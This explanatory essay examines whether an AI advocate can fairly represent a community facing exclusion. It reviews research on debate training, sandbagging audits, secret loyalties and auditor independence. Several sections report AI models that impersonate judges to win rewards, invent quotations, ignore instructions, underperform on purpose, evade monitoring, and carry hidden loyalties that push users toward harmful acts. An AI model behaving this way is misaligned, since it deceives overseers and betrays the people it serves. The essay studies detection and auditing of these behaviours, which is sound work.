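Irving and colleagues give the example of choosing a holiday. Alice proposes Alaska, and Bob proposes Bali, which is warmer. Alice objects that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali. Bob replies that a fast-track service takes only two weeks. A judge who had never thought about passports now knows that the choice depends on whether one can arrive in time. The method assumes that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. It should also discourage omissions, because the copy speaking for a community wins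 more often if it finds a damaging argument that its opponent left out.

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind used the method to train a language model on maths problems. In RLAIF, an AI judge supplies the training rewards. The model played both a solver, which answered the problem, and a critic, which attacked the answer. A weaker model judged each exchange eight times. If six of the eight verdicts favoured the solver, the solver earned a reward of 0.75 and the critic earned 0.25.

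When the researchers trained a solver without a critic, it learned to fool the judge. By late in training, nearly all its answers included comments that impersonated the judge or the critic. Its rewards rose while its accuracy fell. With a critic, the judge stayed reliable for much longer. The solver's accuracy rose to about 75 percent and stayed there, compared with a peak of 73 percent without a critic.

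The rewards also overrode instructions. Kenton and colleagues told the critic to confirm correct solutions, but it learned to quibble with them because it received a higher reward when the judge rejected them. The solver at first followed an instruction to give wrong answers, but learned to ignore it during training. Training that rewards winning might therefore lead a model to ignore a secret instruction to lose.

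It would survive if the excluding party added it after training, on the morning of the hearing. Kenton and colleagues also call their test relatively mild, because they only instructed the model to misbehave rather than training it to. If a developer trained a secret loyalty into the weights, it might be harder to remove.

### Whoever sets the rewards

If rewards override instructions, whoever sets the rewards has great power over the advocate. Kenton and colleagues had to penalise long critiques because in early trials the critic won almost every time by writing at length. That penalty was reasonable, but the side seeking exclusion could use a penalty in the same way to suppress an argument.

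Suppose the advocate's reward is the judge's estimate of the probability that the community is right. In the earlier ten-argument example, that estimate was about 0.70 if the brief mentioned the community's offer to give up the disputed practice, and 0.37 if it did not. If the trainer deducts 0.40 whenever a brief mentions the offer, the advocate gets about 0.30 for including it and 0.37 for omitting it, so it learns to omit the offer and argue everything else as hard as it can.

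The trainer could get a similar result with an honest scoring rule and a biased judge. If the judge used in training always rejected the community's religious arguments, both copies would learn not to make them. The trainer could also give its own copy extra practice after separating the two. Irving and colleagues also warn that if the rewards stop being opposed, the copies could collude on lies that sound consistent.

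Giving both sides the same model does not guarantee that it will argue equally well for each. DeepSeek-R1 appeared to write worse code for some clients, and a model might similarly argue better for excluding a sect than for including it.

An exclusion hearing also differs from the 2018 proposal in who picks the sides. Irving and colleagues wanted both copies to choose what to argue, even if they chose the same answer, so that neither would have to lie. At a hearing, both copies might choose to argue for exclusion because it seemed easier to win, which would leave the community undefended. Someone therefore has to assign one copy to the community, and that copy may have to argue a case it would not have chosen.

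### Mistakes the copies have in common

Opposed rewards encourage each copy to look for its opponent's mistakes, but a copy is unlikely to detect a mistake it would make itself. If the training data included little of the community's own thought, both copies may be unable to make the community's best argument, in which case the judge would not hear it even in a hard-fought debate.

Models from different developers share many mistakes too. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) cites a comparison of 71 models on multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with a third expected by chance. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that the overlap was larger between models from the same developer. More capable models make more similar mistakes, according to *Great Models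 Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025), so the problem may grow as models improve.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts on 568 questions by models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The correlation between two models' errors averaged 0.77, where 0 would mean that the errors were unrelated and 1 that they rose and fell together exactly. Among human forecasters it is typically between 0.1 and 0.3. If three equally accurate forecasters have errors with correlation r, averaging their forecasts leaves this share of the error variance, a standard measure of how large errors are:

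(1 + 2r) ÷ 3

When models' errors have a correlation of 0.77, consulting three models instead of one removes only 15 percent of the variance. Consulting three people instead of one would remove 53 percent if their errors had a correlation of 0.2.

A model from a second developer may still be worth having. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* describes a round-table experiment in which mixing models from different families brought the largest gain, while debate among copies of one model was not effective. But community members are probably a better source of whatever both copies have missed, and the advocate should have to consider the arguments they send it.

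### What debate does for human judges

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested whether debate helps people who start with a mistaken belief, as a decision-maker at an exclusion hearing might. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated little-known scientific and technological developments, and about half of the human judges began with the wrong general idea of the topic. Reading a debate raised the share of correct answers from 41.3 to 57.6 percent. Other judges questioned a single AI adviser that argued for one assigned answer, right or wrong, and their share of correct answers went from 51.3 to 48.8 percent.

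That supports giving a decision-maker two opposed advocates, but each group had fewer than a hundred people, so the 9-point difference between the final scores could be chance. Weaker AI models acting as judges mostly failed to improve, and some got worse. If an excluding party offered an AI decision-maker along with the AI advocate, the evidence supporting the decision-maker would be much poorer.

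Rhetorical tricks can also sway human judges. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) had 369 people judge AI debates about who was guilty in detective stories. In most of the debates, one side used jargon, padding, logical fallacies or an early framing of the evidence. Verdicts moved by 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used these methods, whether it was right or wrong. The researchers had kept only versions that swayed at least one AI judge, so ordinary rhetoric may have less effect. Still, an excluding party could train its own copy to use such tricks and penalise the community's copy for using them, without removing any of the community's arguments.

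Letting a debater reply to criticism helps the judge. When Kenton and colleagues weakened their judge, the critic learned to invent quotations from the solver's work, and the judge often accepted them as real. The judge became more reliable when the solver could answer, although the solver also started writing in capital letters and making accusations.

### Mill and the sincere opponent

John Stuart Mill would have objected to a supplied advocate even if its rewards were fair. In *Of the Liberty of Thought and Discussion*, the second chapter of *On Liberty* (1859), he argues that people must hear opponents' arguments "from persons who actually believe them; who defend them in earnest", and not only from their own teachers, who will attach refutations.

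Mill gives two reasons for hearing a doctrine from people who believe it. Believers know it in its most plausible form, including the parts that explain and justify the rest. And a listener who has never faced an earnest opponent does not feel the full force of the objections to their own view. Where no real opponents exist, Mill accepts the strongest arguments a skilful devil's advocate can think of as a substitute. A challenged community does exist, so by Mill's standard an AI advocate could help its members but should not replace them.

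The psychologist Charlan Nemeth has tested how devil's advocates affect listeners. In an early experiment, described in Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018), groups of four considered how much compensation an injured person should get. Participants sat behind partitions and communicated by computer, and every argument they read was scripted. Each learned that two of the others also favoured a low award. In some groups the remaining member argued for a high one, either sincerely or because the experimenter had asked for a devil's advocate, and the arguments were the same in both cases. Afterwards, people who had faced a sincere dissenter listed thoughts on both sides, while those who had faced a devil's advocate listed more thoughts supporting their original view.

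Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001), in *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent*, then looked at whether it helps if the devil's advocate is sincere. Groups of four discussed a management problem for eight rounds, and an accomplice typed the same scripted dissent in every group. In one condition the accomplice appeared to be a sincere dissenter. In the other three, the experimenter had asked the accomplice to play devil's advocate, and the group knew that the accomplice agreed with the script, knew that the accomplice disagreed, or did not know what the accomplice thought.

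Participants then proposed as many solutions as they could. Those who had faced the sincere dissenter proposed more and better solutions than those who had faced any of the devil's advocates. It made no difference whether the devil's advocate believed the script. In an interview for Behavioral Scientist's *Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, Nemeth says that nobody can argue with a person who is pretending.

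Everyone at an exclusion hearing would know that the AI advocate had been given its side, so a decision-maker might discount its arguments even if the AI believed them. However, Nemeth and colleagues studied small groups solving a problem together, whereas judges hear lawyers argue assigned cases every day. The researchers also counted ideas and did not measure whether anyone reached a correct verdict.

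### Four models and 145 questions

Every dissenter in Nemeth's experiments used the same script, so the experiments cannot show whether belief helps a speaker argue. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) studied this with language models. The debaters were OpenAI's o3 and GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, all since overtaken by newer models.

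The researchers started with 300 questions of opinion, mostly moral dilemmas. One was whether a scientist should continue a project that the military would probably use for mass destruction. They asked each model every question five times and took the most common answer as the model's belief. Then they reworded the questions and dropped every one on which any model changed its answer, which left 145.

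For each question, the researchers also invented a judge whose outlook conflicted with the model's belief. If a model put duty above retribution, for example, they described the judge as vindictive and inclined towards vigilante justice. They told the model that its goal was to convince this judge and asked which side it wanted to defend. The models often abandoned their own position for the one the judge would like, but they rarely switched when the researchers did not describe the judge. The difference was far too large to be due to chance, both when the model expected an opponent and when it expected to advise the judge alone.

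In the debates that followed, each debater had three turns of about 200 words. The judge was Claude 3.5 Haiku, a weaker model. The researchers told it to be objective and gave it none of the invented personalities. In the simultaneous format, each pair of models argued both sides of every question. OpenAI's o3 was the strongest debater, beating Claude in 61 percent of their debates, GPT-4o in 69 percent and Gemini in 80 percent.

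The researchers then gave each model two chess-style ratings, one for debates in which it defended its own belief and one for debates in which it argued against that belief. All four models were more persuasive when defending what they believed. In a second format, where the debaters took turns, Claude was almost as persuasive as o3 when both argued for their beliefs, but its overall rating was about 100 points lower, largely because it did much worse when arguing against its beliefs. A community could therefore receive a very capable model and lose much of the benefit because the model disagreed with the community's position.

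Taking turns also favoured the second speaker in five of the six pairings. Irving and colleagues had anticipated this kind of problem and suggested holding each debate twice, reversing the order the second time, which an exclusion hearing could also do.

Finally, the researchers had GPT-5 compare two arguments by the same debater on the same question, one for the debater's belief and one against it, without telling it which was which. GPT-5 more often judged the argument against the debater's belief clearer, more relevant and better supported by evidence, even though the debaters were less persuasive when arguing that side.

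### Why better-rated arguments might lose

Carro and colleagues suggest that lying takes effort. People who lie often tell longer, more elaborate stories, which a reader may mistake for quality. They add that it is unclear how far this applies to AI systems, which work very differently from human minds.

The judge's own opinions could explain both results more simply. Haiku chose the same position in about 85 percent of its rulings on a given question, or about 20 of a typical set of 24 simultaneous rulings, regardless of who was arguing. Many of the questions, such as whether a student should look up answers during an online exam, also had an obvious answer. If all four debaters and the judge think cheating is wrong, a debater defending it is arguing against the judge's belief as well as its own, and would usually lose even if its own belief had no effect on how well it argued.

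A debater in that situation can't rely on the judge's sympathy, so it may give more evidence and explain itself more carefully. GPT-5 would reward that effort because it was grading individual arguments, whereas Haiku had to decide which position was right. A fairer test would use only questions on which the debaters disagreed, so that each position could be argued both by a model that believed it and by one that was assigned to defend it.

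Like the debater defending cheating, an advocate for a community that most people find abhorrent could write the better brief and still lose. An auditor who graded only the writing could certify an advocate that persuades nobody. The auditor should therefore check whether the advocate's briefs change the minds of readers who start out hostile, and compare the result with what other models achieve for the same community.

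### Pleasing a hostile judge

AI researchers use the term "sycophancy" for a model's tendency to tell people what they want to hear. A sycophantic advocate with an assigned side could not switch to the judge's position, but it could still concede too much. Good lawyers look for premises that a hostile judge already accepts. A sycophantic advocate might go further and abandon what its client cares about. If the client were a sect that considers its practice sacred, the advocate might argue only that the practice is harmless and dying out. The judge might then spare the sect on terms that its members could never accept.

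Mill saw the same thing in people who hold unpopular views. Under social pressure, they offer arguments "meant for their hearers" and withhold the ones that convinced them. To prevent this, the community should decide which claims its advocate must defend and which concessions it may make, much as a defendant decides whether to plead guilty.

### Belief or reward

In the 2025 experiment, a model counts as believing an answer if it keeps giving that answer when researchers repeat or reword the question. The four models were very consistent, but Carro and colleagues acknowledge that consistency is a relatively weak measure of belief. A consistent answer might reflect something like conviction, or merely a habit that the developer trained into the model. Either way, it did not stop the models from choosing to argue the other side once they had read about the judge.

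A trainer could produce this kind of belief by fine-tuning a model on the community's scriptures and commentaries until it reliably gave the community's answers. This might well improve the model's arguments, since it would learn them from the people who know them best. But the same trainer could add a secret loyalty that questions about doctrine would not reveal. A sincere-sounding advocate therefore needs the same checks on its training as any other advocate.

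An advocate does not have to hold the view it defends. Lawyers defend clients they think are guilty, and Kenton and colleagues' model learned to pursue its reward even when instructed to do otherwise. But the excluding party must not control that reward, so someone else should set the scoring rule, choose the judge used in training, and keep a record of both for the community to inspect. Even fair rewards might work less well than they did in maths. Kenton and colleagues warn that an AI judge may be much worse at telling a sound argument from a merely persuasive one when no answer is verifiably correct.

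Rewards also cannot turn an advocate into the earnest believer Mill wanted, and Nemeth's results suggest that listeners may respond differently to someone who is only playing a role. Members of the community should therefore be able to speak at the hearing and answer the decision-maker's questions themselves, with the advocate's help.

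## Two experiments in auditing models for underperformance and secret loyalty

Fair rewards help a community only if the trainer used them. The side seeking exclusion could publish one scoring rule and train on another, or add a secret loyalty afterwards, so someone has to examine the finished model. Researchers have run two experiments on how well auditors can do this when the trainer has tried to hide the fault. In one, models underperformed on purpose, and in the other, models were secretly loyal to a politician.

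### Five models, two of them holding back

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black et al., 2025) describes a contest organised by researchers from Anthropic, the research group FAR.AI and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. A red team of three or four people prepared five models, training two to hold back during tests and keeping the other three honest. It also gave some models harmless quirks of style to mislead the other side. A blue team of similar size then had to say which models were holding back, and on which tasks.

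The tasks included reasoning puzzles, programming problems, hard science questions, hacking exercises and noughts and crosses. Of the two underperforming models, the one codenamed Cedar held back on many of these tasks, and Oak held back only on the hacking exercises. To prove that these two models were not simply weak, the red team kept a secret key for each that restored its ability without helping with the task. The blue team had the weights of all five models and a small honest model for comparison, but did not know how the red team had trained any of them.

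In the first phase, the blue team had 160 person-hours. It could read the models' answers, try different instructions and measure activity inside the models, but it could not train them. It classified only one of the five models correctly, while tossing a coin for each would have got 2.5 right on average. It caught Oak, but it wrongly cleared Cedar and accused all three honest models, giving each of those three a better than 90 percent chance of holding back. These estimates were probably exaggerated, because the rules required at least 90 percent confidence in an accusation to win. In its report, the team was confident that Cedar was the only model fit to release.

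One of the honest models, Yew, was a disguised copy of the small model that the blue team was using for comparison. The team estimated a 95 percent chance that Yew was holding back, because they had expected a more capable model and mistook ordinary errors for deliberate ones. An auditor who expects a brilliant advocate and gets a mediocre one could easily make the same mistake.

If this audit had decided which advocates could appear at a hearing, it would have admitted one that was holding back and rejected three honest ones. Such mistakes could help the side seeking exclusion even if it had not corrupted the auditor.

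The blue team had done better in a practice round, where it had 40 person-hours and the red team made little effort to fool it. It caught one of two underperforming models and flagged no honest ones. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) report a similar success at Anthropic, where a person working with an automated auditor identified three models trained to sabotage the company and cleared two harmless ones. The three models had not been trained to conceal the sabotage. These audits suggest that auditors can find faults that nobody has tried very hard to hide, but an excluding party that had sabotaged an advocate would have a strong reason to hide it.

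### Why questions and answers were not enough

The blue team read large numbers of answers, with help from AI tools, and found nothing suspicious in Cedar's, where the mistakes looked like those of a genuinely weaker model. The AI tools were also too quick to flag models as suspicious. One suggested that an honest model, which had scored 49.9 percent on the science questions, had aimed for a score that would attract no attention.

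The team then looked for prompts that would bring out hidden ability. It gave the models worked examples and tried sixteen other prompts, including Bible verses. Some honest models improved more than Cedar did, and different models responded to different prompts, so the comparison model was a poor guide to what was normal. The team never found a principled way to tell whether an improvement was suspicious.

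A model's written reasoning may not reveal that it is underperforming either. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra underperformed without being detected in tests that pushed it to evade monitoring.

The best evidence in the first phase came from probes, which are simple statistical tests of a model's internal activity and require access to its weights. The blue team trained its probes to distinguish a model told to be honest from one told to be dishonest. On Cedar, the probes suggested deception across many tasks, a more consistent pattern than on any other model. But the red team's quirks also set off the probes on an honest model, and the probes failed on Oak. The blue team didn't trust them enough to change its verdict.

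After the contest, Taylor and colleagues tried other methods that use the weights, such as adding random noise to them. They found no strong evidence that any of these would have won the contest.

### One worked answer

In the second phase, the blue team had another 80 person-hours and could train the models. It fine-tuned them on a single worked answer that a stronger model had written for a task, then checked whether their scores on that kind of task rose. Cedar's scores rose sharply, to above the level the red team could reach with its secret key.

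| Model | Was it holding back? | Blue team's estimate before training | Estimate after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Yes, on many tasks | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Yes, on hacking exercises | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | No | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | No | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | No | 95% | 95% |

The blue team had now judged Cedar and Maple correctly, but it had talked itself out of its correct suspicion of Oak. It ran out of time before it could train Oak on a worked hacking exercise. When the researchers did this after the contest, Oak's score rose by about 35 percentage points. One worked answer was therefore enough to restore full performance in both underperforming models, though the team saw this in only one during the contest.

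Oak's secret key had raised its score by only 13 points, so some of the 35 points probably came from ordinary learning. Honest models learned too, as a worked answer raised Baobab's score on the science questions by 10 points and the comparison model gained 10 points on a set of puzzles. Most models became nearly perfect at noughts and crosses because the opponent always played the same way and they could copy the winning moves.

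A rise in score after training therefore does not prove that a model was holding back. Taylor and colleagues conclude that underperformance may be easier to remove than to detect, and they advise developers to train it away without waiting for proof. This would suit a challenged community that mainly wants a good advocate, but not one that wants the hearing stopped because the excluding party has cheated, since that requires evidence.

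If a model underperforms on only one kind of task, the worked answer also has to come from that kind of task. Training Cedar on a science question raised its score by 17 points on the hacking exercises and 41 points at noughts and crosses. But Oak, which held back on only one kind of task, did not improve on that task when trained on others. An advocate that argued badly for just one community would resemble Oak, so training it on excellent briefs for other clients might not fix the fault, and the community would need a worked example of its own case.

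### Tasks with answers to check

The researchers could check the result of every task in the contest. A program either worked or did not, and a hacking exercise ended when the model found a hidden piece of text. The blue team could therefore choose a worked answer it knew was right and see from the scores whether training had helped.

Advocacy has neither advantage, because someone would first have to write an excellent brief for the community, and briefs are hard to grade. Taylor and colleagues acknowledge that an ideal example of open-ended work may be impossible to produce, and that underperformance on such work may also be harder to detect.

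The invented case files described earlier would make part of the work checkable, and a brief that used the planted argument could serve as the worked answer. But an advocate could learn to search case files thoroughly and still make poor use of a community's theology or history.

The contest had other limits. Only one blue team took part, and both underperforming models in the main round came from the same original model, Meta's Llama 3.3. The red team also trained them directly to underperform. A hostile trainer would do something similar, but such models may be easier to restore than one that underperforms strategically, without such training.

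The auditors had an advantage they would lack in a real dispute, because the rules forbade the red team from training its models against tests that use the models' internal activity. A party seeking exclusion would not be bound by that rule, so probes that worked on Cedar might fail on an advocate that party supplied.

### When the supervisor is weaker than the model

The blue team took its worked answers from a model stronger than the ones it was auditing. But the best model a challenged community could trust would more often be weaker than the advocate it had been offered.

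In May 2026, The Decoder's *Researchers may have found a way to stop AI models from intentionally playing dumb* described an experiment on this problem by Ryd and colleagues. A red team trained OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b to give plausible wrong answers in up to 90 percent of cases when instructed to. A blue team then tried to recover the model's real ability using ten answers known to be correct and a weaker model, either GPT-4o-mini or the much weaker Llama 3.1-8B. The tasks were olympiad mathematics, science questions and competitive programming.

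The blue team could train the strong model to imitate its weak supervisor's answers, or it could have the supervisor grade the strong model's answers and reward the good ones.

| Training method | Share of the model's real ability recovered |
|---|---|
| Imitating GPT-4o-mini's answers | 85–94% |
| Imitating Llama 3.1-8B's answers, mathematics | 40% |
| Imitating ten answers known to be correct | 83–99% |
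| Rewards alone, mathematics | Almost always none |
| Imitation followed by rewards | 88–99%, even with Llama 3.1-8B |

Rewards alone failed because the model learned to write wrong answers that convinced its supervisor. Rewarding it only for the ten known answers also failed, because it hardly ever gave a correct answer to reward. Imitation broke the model's habit of answering wrongly, so it began to produce correct answers that the rewards could reinforce.

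Weak supervision was much less effective if the model could tell training from real use. Such a model could answer correctly during training and return to underperforming afterwards. With the weaker supervisor, the share of ability recovered fell from 88 to 36 percent in mathematics and from 99 to 60 percent in science.

An exclusion hearing would be hard to disguise as a practice case. The community could replace the names in its practice cases and in the real one, but a capable model might still recognise a famous dispute from the facts. The excluding party might also supply secret evidence that appeared only in the real case. If the advocate behaved well only in practice, the training would have achieved little.

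A community that trained its advocate on briefs might not know whether it had recovered 99 percent of the model's ability or 36 percent. Ryd and colleagues could calculate a recovery rate because they had the correct answers and knew how well the model performed when it wasn't holding back. Their experiment also used short questions that took a single step to answer, whereas an advocate preparing a long case could hide poor work in many places.

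Still, ten good examples recovered most of the ability in every subject. Even a small community could probably assemble ten strong briefs, perhaps by asking its scholars and experienced lawyers to write them. It would also need the advocate's weights, or at least permission to fine-tune it. If it fine-tuned the advocate on the excluding party's servers, it would give its opponent ten of its best briefs.

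### A loyalty to one politician

A model with a secret loyalty may be working as hard as it can, but for someone else. Such favouritism can also arise without anyone planning it. In July 2025, xAI's Grok 4 turned out to be consulting the stated views of Elon Musk, the company's founder, before answering some politically sensitive questions, according to *A research agenda for secret loyalties*. xAI said it had not intended this behaviour, which arose from the model's knowledge of who had made it.

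For *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (May 2026), Lamerton and Roger deliberately trained secret loyalties into three sizes of Qwen-2.5, an open-weight Chinese model. The three versions have 1.5 billion, 7 billion and 32 billion parameters (the numbers that make up the weights), and all are small by current standards. After fine-tuning, the models encouraged users towards extreme and harmful acts that would benefit a particular politician, but only in narrow circumstances. Otherwise they behaved like ordinary assistants.

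In the right circumstances, models of every size showed the loyalty in about 70 percent of conversations. When the researchers substituted a different politician, the loyalty appeared in at most 1 percent.

Lamerton and Roger then tested how an auditor's prior knowledge affected what they could find by questioning the models. They used five fixed sets of ten questions and asked each question three times. Some questions were directly about secret loyalties, and others were meant to get the model to reveal one indirectly.

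| Level | What the auditor knows | Most answers revealing the loyalty in any set, three main models |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Models can have hidden objectives | 0% |
| 2 | Models can have secret loyalties | 0% |
| 3 | As level 2, and when this loyalty activates | 0% |
| 4 | As level 2, and whom it benefits | 17% |
| 5 | Both when it activates and whom it benefits | Not treated as an audit |

At the first three levels, each model gave 450 answers without revealing anything, so the true rate of revealing answers at those levels is probably below 1 percent. Even knowing when the loyalty activated did not help the auditor, who had to know the beneficiary.

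In a dispute over exclusion, the community would suspect its advocate of serving the excluding party, so the community's position is closest to level 4.

### How much 17 percent would help

The 7-billion-parameter model revealed its loyalty in five of its 30 answers to the direct questions, which gives the figure of 17 percent. But an auditor needs only one good disclosure. If each answer had an independent one-in-six chance of revealing the loyalty, 30 answers would almost certainly include at least one that did.

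But that was the best result at level 4. Across all five sets and the three main models, about 21 of 450 answers (5 percent) revealed the loyalty. Lamerton and Roger also trained three versions of the 7-billion-parameter model on data in which the harmful examples were much rarer. Those models still showed the loyalty in 56 to 65 percent of conversations in the right circumstances, but only two of their 450 answers at level 4 revealed it.

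Genuine confessions are also hard to recognise, because models under pressure often invent hidden loyalties, especially if the question suggests one. Across all the audits, the AI grader marked 106 answers as revealing the loyalty, but the researchers accepted only 71 when they checked by hand. They could check because they had installed the loyalty and knew what a true confession would contain. An outside auditor wouldn't know this, and might disqualify a faithful advocate that had merely agreed with a leading question.

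Lamerton and Roger also used Petri, a tool in which one AI system holds long conversations with another to look for bad behaviour. At levels 1 to 4, Petri's scores did not reliably separate the trained models from untrained ones. At level 5, the three main models showed the loyal behaviour in 40 to 50 percent of conversations. But the smallest untrained model gave loyal-looking answers in 70 percent, because it was bad at refusing extreme requests. An auditor who had not tested untrained models for comparison could have mistaken such answers for evidence of secret loyalty.

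Substituting another beneficiary, a form of paired test, gave clearer results. With full knowledge, the fixed questions drew out the loyal behaviour in 18 percent of answers for the real beneficiary and in 4 to 8 percent for four other politicians. *A framework for detecting secret loyalties in AI*, a weekend project on one small model, also found that direct questions failed while swapping company names exposed favouritism. However, when Lamerton and Roger made a similar comparison using Petri at level 4, they found no meaningful difference, apparently because the conversations seldom activated the loyalty.

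A paired test therefore has to recreate the circumstances that activate the loyalty. A challenged community could guess some of them, since an excluding party would presumably want the advocate to fail when it argued against exclusion. Realistic practice hearings might bring the auditor closer to level 5. But the trainer could have chosen a narrower condition the auditor would never think to try, and testing every combination of beneficiary and circumstance quickly becomes impractical.

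The loyal behaviour in this experiment was also obvious once it appeared, because the model encouraged political violence. An advocate that betrayed its client by leaving out one argument would still look helpful.

### Reading the training data

Lamerton and Roger got better results by examining the models' training data. They gave Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, 100 randomly chosen conversations from each dataset and asked it to rate how worrying each conversation was from 1 to 5, without telling it what to look for.

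| Share of the data that was harmful | Harmful conversations expected in 100 | Conversations rated 5 | Of those, how many were harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12.5% | About 12 | 7 | 5 |
| 6.25% | About 6 | 5 | 3 |
| 3.125% | About 3 | 3 | 1 |

Claude probably gave its top rating to fewer than half of the harmful conversations, but finding one is enough to start an investigation. The three models trained on these data sets had revealed almost nothing under questioning. At the rates in the bottom row, reading a thousand conversations would turn up about ten harmful ones and twenty false alarms, though this estimate is rough because the samples are so small.

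The harmful examples concerned political violence, and a reader would notice them even without suspecting a secret loyalty. Examples that taught an advocate to lose quietly might be ordinary briefs, each missing its strongest argument, and none would look alarming on its own. To find the fault, an auditor would have to check whether the briefs for the challenged community were systematically weaker than those for other clients.

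More careful attackers could also hide a trait in data that looks innocent. *A research agenda for secret loyalties* therefore considers inspecting the data's content insufficient on its own. A trainer can also create a bias through rewards, as in the earlier example of a penalty for mentioning the community's best argument. That fault would be in the scoring rule or the judge used in training, so an auditor who received only the texts would miss it.

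The excluding party might also hand over clean data that it never used in training. An auditor who arrived after training would find this hard to rule out. It would be safer for someone independent to receive copies of the data, scoring rules and intermediate versions of the model during training. The auditor could then rerun short stretches of training and check that each led from one version to the next.

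### Weights are easier to retrain than to read

The methods in these experiments require different kinds of access, and the excluding party may be willing to grant some kinds and refuse others.

| Method | Access it needs | What it can reveal | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading answers and trying new instructions | Questions and answers | Careless or unconcealed faults | Honest models can look guilty |
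| Asking about a loyalty | Questions and answers | Sometimes a loyalty whose beneficiary the auditor knows | Invented confessions |
| Paired tests | Questions and answers | Worse work for one client | Must recreate the right circumstances |
| Probes | Weights | Signs of deception in internal activity | Harmless quirks can trigger them |
| Training on worked answers | Weights or a fine-tuning service | Ability that the model was not showing | Honest models improve too |
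| Reading the training data | The data, with proof that it is complete | Examples that taught the fault | Subtle examples look innocent |

An auditor who has a model's weights may still be unable to interpret them. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models, gave each one of 14 hidden behaviours, and further trained it not to admit the behaviour. One behaviour was a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests. An AI investigator based on Claude Haiku 4.5 examined each model and made ten guesses about what was wrong with it. A run succeeded if any guess was right.

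The investigator succeeded in 35.5 percent of runs using ordinary conversation. The best tool, which had a second model write many varied prompts, raised that to 58.0 percent and did not need the weights. None of the tools that used the models' internal activity did as well. Success depended heavily on how a model had learned its behaviour. The best tool succeeded in more than 80 percent of runs when the model had learned from documents describing the behaviour, even after the more effective of two kinds of concealment training. But when the model had learned from sample conversations and then had the same concealment training, no tool improved on ordinary conversation by more than about two percentage points.

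These success rates are much higher than the zero that Lamerton and Roger found, partly because some of the 14 behaviours, such as flattering the user, show up in everyday conversation, while a secret loyalty with a narrow trigger does not. But Sheshadri and colleagues found that their investigator often ignored useful tools or misread the evidence, so one built on today's much stronger models might find more with the same access.

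For now, the best reason to insist on the weights is that an auditor can use them to retrain the advocate, which worked on both Cedar and Oak. Retraining may also help find secret loyalties. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) describes a method that trains a model on examples of a suspected behaviour and uses how it learns as evidence of whether the behaviour was already there. The auditor needs examples of the behaviour but doesn't need to know what triggers it. A challenged community could supply the examples, since it knows what betrayal by its advocate would look like. The method is still a proof of concept, and nobody has established how often it misses a hidden behaviour or finds one that isn't there.

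An auditor also needs enough time. The blue team missed Oak because its 80 hours ran out. A party seeking exclusion could deliver the weights a week before the hearing and still truthfully claim to have allowed a full audit. The timetable should allow time to test the advocate on cases like the community's, retrain it and test it again.

Auditors increasingly rely on AI tools. Several of these experiments used Claude models as investigator, grader or data reader, and in a real dispute the best model for this work might belong to the excluding party. *A research agenda for secret loyalties* warns that someone with access to the training process could compromise the monitor as well as the model, and it cites research in which a few dozen training examples were enough to plant a hidden fault in a safety filter. It recommends that governments get their evaluation tools from a different source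 than the systems they evaluate. Even an auditor who doesn't work for the excluding party would be compromised if that party had built the auditor's tools.

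## Who picks and pays the auditor in Gujarat's factories and at AI companies

An auditor with good tools and full access may still report whatever suits the paying client. Economists measured this effect in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories hired the firms that checked their pollution. AI companies also choose most of the outsiders who examine their models, and largely set the terms.

### Pollution readings just under the limit

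Since 1996, Gujarat's High Court has required highly polluting factories to submit a yearly audit. For most of them, a private firm visits three times, samples the air and water, and reports to the state regulator. The factory picks the firm and pays it. Under safeguards the court added, auditors need a new certificate every two years, cannot audit the same factory for more than three years running, and can lose their certificate for a false report.

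The safeguards did not work. Factories paid an average of about 24,000 rupees ($480) for an audit, but doing one properly at a typical textile plant cost about 40,000 rupees, so many auditors were presumably inventing readings.

*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year trial of different rules at 473 factories around Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers, working with the regulator, picked 233 factories at random for the new rules and left the other 240 under the old ones. They assigned each of the 233 an auditor at random and paid the auditor 45,000 rupees from a common pool, whatever the audit found. Engineering colleges repeated a fifth of the readings without warning, typically within a couple of weeks. In the second year, pay also depended on accuracy. The half of the auditors whose readings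 best matched the colleges' received 52,500 rupees per audit, and the worst quarter received 35,000.

Near the end of the trial, the engineers also made surprise visits to factories still under the old rules. The auditors had reported 7 percent of these factories over the legal limit for particulates (soot and dust), but the engineers found 59 percent over it. Almost three-quarters of the auditors' readings were just under the limit, low enough to pass but not so low as to look suspicious.

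Across all pollutants, 29 percent of readings under the old rules falsely showed that a factory complied. The new rules cut that by 23 percentage points, or about 80 percent. Pollution fell by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, a unit based on how widely readings normally vary. Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest factories, which had the most reason to cut pollution because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for large violations. The share of readings within the limits hardly changed. The 0.21 estimate depends partly on a few very dirty factories in the comparison group, and capping the most extreme readings lowers it to between 0.11 and 0.14.

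Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at the same time and reported more pollution under the new ones, so replacing bad auditors with better ones does not fully explain the improvement. A reputable firm hired by the side seeking exclusion could still write a misleading report on an AI advocate.

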